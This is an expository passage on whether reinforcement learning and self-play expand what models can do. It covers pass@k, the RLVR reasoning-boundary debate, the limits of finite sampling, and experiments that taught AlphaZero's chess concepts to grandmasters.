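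A second experiment ran the self-play loop on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds. The table shows the estimated epiplexity of each round's tasks, in thousands of bits.

| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
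| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose for all three types of task, including from 0.15 to 0.94 for abduction. Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop's rewards can look healthy while its supply of learnable information is unstable. They also state that rewards gradually increased across all three types, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell from −0.15 to −0.46.

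The estimates look suspicious. Induction tasks always score either about 76 or about 465, and the other two columns also jump between two levels. The estimation method may be the cause. A fresh model makes several passes over the tasks, and the estimate compares the model's losses during the first pass with its losses after whichever pass gives the shortest total description. If a slight change in the data moves the best stopping point to another pass, the estimate can change sharply even though the tasks have hardly changed.

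Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not yet widely validated and that learnable structure is not always useful. Their experiment does not test their remedies, because the self-play run neither enlarged the model nor used outside sources. AlphaZero is a counterexample to any general version of their requirements, since its network stayed the same size and used no documents. They could reply that language models are a different case. In their conference slides, they point out that self-play between a proposer and a solver is closer to a curriculum that the model sets for itself, and is not a zero-sum game.

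### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually test whether training lets a model solve new problems by comparing its *pass@k* before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, this is 1% at k = 1 and 92% at k = 256.

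In practice, researchers sample n responses to each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible k-response selections that contain no correct response. With two correct responses out of 256, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@128 is 75%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

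Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The starting models were base models for mathematics, and models already trained to follow instructions for programming and visual tasks. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

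| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The trained model did far better than the base model with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model matched or beat it, and further training made the trained model worse. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding the solutions it already has but gives it no new ones.

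They also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not.

Their claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones is somewhat too strong. After 150 steps, the trained model was still a point ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. A model trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, was slightly ahead of the base model on both Omni-MATH and MATH-500. These differences are small, but they fit better with the trained models' advantage nearly disappearing than with the base model always winning.

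### Lucky guesses and likely reasoning

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, or about 19 out of 30. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. They also read the responses to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore explains some, but not most, of the successes with many attempts. Guessing matters less in programming, where a response has to pass a set of tests.

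Yue and colleagues also measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, similar to that of the responses the base model was most likely to generate. This suggests that training had not introduced a new way of reasoning, but the test covered only two problems.

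By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which trained on reasoning by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat its own base model at every k. The boundary around the base model explains the difference, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions supplied whole lines of reasoning from outside it, while the answer key supplied only verdicts on reasoning the model already produced.

### Prolonged training and the state of the dispute

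The main reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. According to a survey of reasoning models by Yang and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that the set of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar types of problem, and levelled off on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a two-stage explanation. Early training favours responses that are already likely, which can narrow the range of solvable problems, while longer training makes rarer responses more likely, which widens it. That would reconcile the two findings, but in the experiment above pass@256 on Omni-MATH was still falling at step 450, and it is unknown whether it would later have recovered.

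Some of the clearest evidence for expansion comes from mazes. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model that reads images to solve mazes. The base model solved none of the mazes that needed at least five steps and two turns, in up to 512 attempts. The trained model solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns, but almost none of the much longer ones.

Research from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement by counting gains and losses separately. If pass@256 stays at 60% during training, the model may be solving the same problems as before, or it may have started solving a tenth of the problems and stopped solving another tenth. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable, but more were lost as training went on. It also found that restricting updates to the hardest group of problems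 raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on the losses. It tries to protect problems that the base model rarely solves, and attributes most of its method's advantage to not losing them, although it tested only one model family on two mathematics benchmarks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This shows that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but not that it can do so without an external signal, which here was the teacher's guidance.

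Studies of the network's internals reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose connection with reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and suggests that training built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both may be right, since they examined different things. However, failing to detect a feature's connection with reasoning early in training is only weak evidence that the base model lacked the feature.

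The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Training also seems to let the model solve some new problems, but often leaves it unable to solve others that it could solve before. Yang and colleagues add that conflicting results often reflect differences in how well the base model already fits the task.

### Why a finite k cannot prove absence

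Part of the dispute is theoretical. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of algorithms makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, and treats this as support for the view that training only selects among existing abilities. But a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so it could produce any finite text, however unlikely. The proof therefore rules out very little unless "never" means "not in practice".

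The meaning of "in practice" depends on k. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, producing one particular 100-token solution by chance would take about 10⁵¹⁸ attempts. At that k, every model can already solve every problem, so training could not make any new problem solvable.

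For realistic values of k, a model that fails all k attempts at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. If a model succeeds with probability p, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/k. After 512 failures on one maze, a success rate of up to about one in 170 remains plausible. Failures on many mazes together give a tighter limit on the average rate, but they can't show that it is zero. The same applies when a trained model seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem.

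The results at the largest k are also the least certain. Yue and colleagues usually sampled only as many responses as the largest k they plotted. In that case, the formula gives 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single response can decide whether a problem counts as solvable. They also gave base models the same instructions as trained ones, without worked examples, and the base models might have solved more problems with a better prompt.

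A tiny but nonzero success rate can still matter, because the same weights handle every problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so it would probably not solve it in 1,024 attempts. Suppose training on easier problems then raises the success rate for each step to 90%. The model now solves the hard problem 35% of the time, even though it was never rewarded for solving it.

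The base model already contained each of the ten steps, but training made the whole problem solvable within a few thousand attempts. A claim about whether a model can solve a problem therefore needs to specify the number of attempts, the prompt and the length limit. Otherwise, two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the base model already contained the solution.

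### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Pass@k does not measure whether a model has found something new to people, because that depends on what people know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned from self-play and that even the best players did not know. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

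They represented a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's internal activations. At each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to others. Let z⁺ be the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along an inferior one. A concept that explains the preference should be more present in the preferred line at every step t, so Schut and colleagues solved

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

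Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries keeps the concept simple. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. The search for advanced ideas used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting directions were not useful, so they applied two filters:

- *Teachability.* An earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in positions of the given type, trained on examples of the concept. Schut and colleagues kept the concept only if this improved the student's play in new examples more than training on random positions did. They removed 97.6% of the concepts at this stage, because no suitable student agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of moves.
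- *Novelty.* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed a further 27.1% of those that remained.

The novelty filter compares the concept with the AlphaZero network's representations of 17,184 positions sampled from human games. It can show that an idea is unusual in those games, but it cannot rule out that some player has had it.

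Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles based on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
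| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the grandmasters had to learn, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, so the new part may have been the combination. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of the four afterwards.

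Performance improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which is too small if it measures variation among concepts, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still larger than chance alone would produce, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

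The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other difficult positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have prompted players to look for more surprising moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to this. The test on networks included a comparison with random positions, so the evidence that the concepts are teachable is stronger for networks than for people.

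*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one grandmaster who apparently did not learn the concept of building up space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The player matched AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying and missed it in another afterwards. The paper also reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what the players understood.

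### One system, four answers

Each of the four claims has a different answer for AlphaZero's chess run. If the boundary encloses the network, the search, the training program and the rules of chess, nothing crosses it once training starts.

| Claim | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It carries more information about the world | No | Apart from random numbers, everything it learned follows from the rules and the program |
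| It can state what was already implied | Yes | The rules determine the value of every position, and the trained network can estimate that value at once |
| It can solve what was out of reach | Yes | Before training, it would almost never have won a game against a strong opponent |
| It has found something new to people | Partly | Some of its concepts match human ones, and others seem to have surprised grandmasters |

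The training made explicit what was in the rules, not what was in the network's original weights, which were random. The gain in reach is also beyond dispute, which is rare for language models. Suppose three moves in 30 are good enough at each of 40 turns. A player that moves at random would get through the game once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so the exact choice of k hardly matters. Yue and colleagues draw a related contrast between language models and AlphaGo Zero. A language model starts with a pretrained prior that makes sensible responses likely enough to earn rewards, but the same prior may keep it from exploring far beyond them.

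Being new to people is the only one of these properties that can change while the weights stay the same. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. AlphaZero discovered these concepts itself, but players had long known them. The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted may eventually stop being new to people, once enough players have learned them, without any change to AlphaZero.
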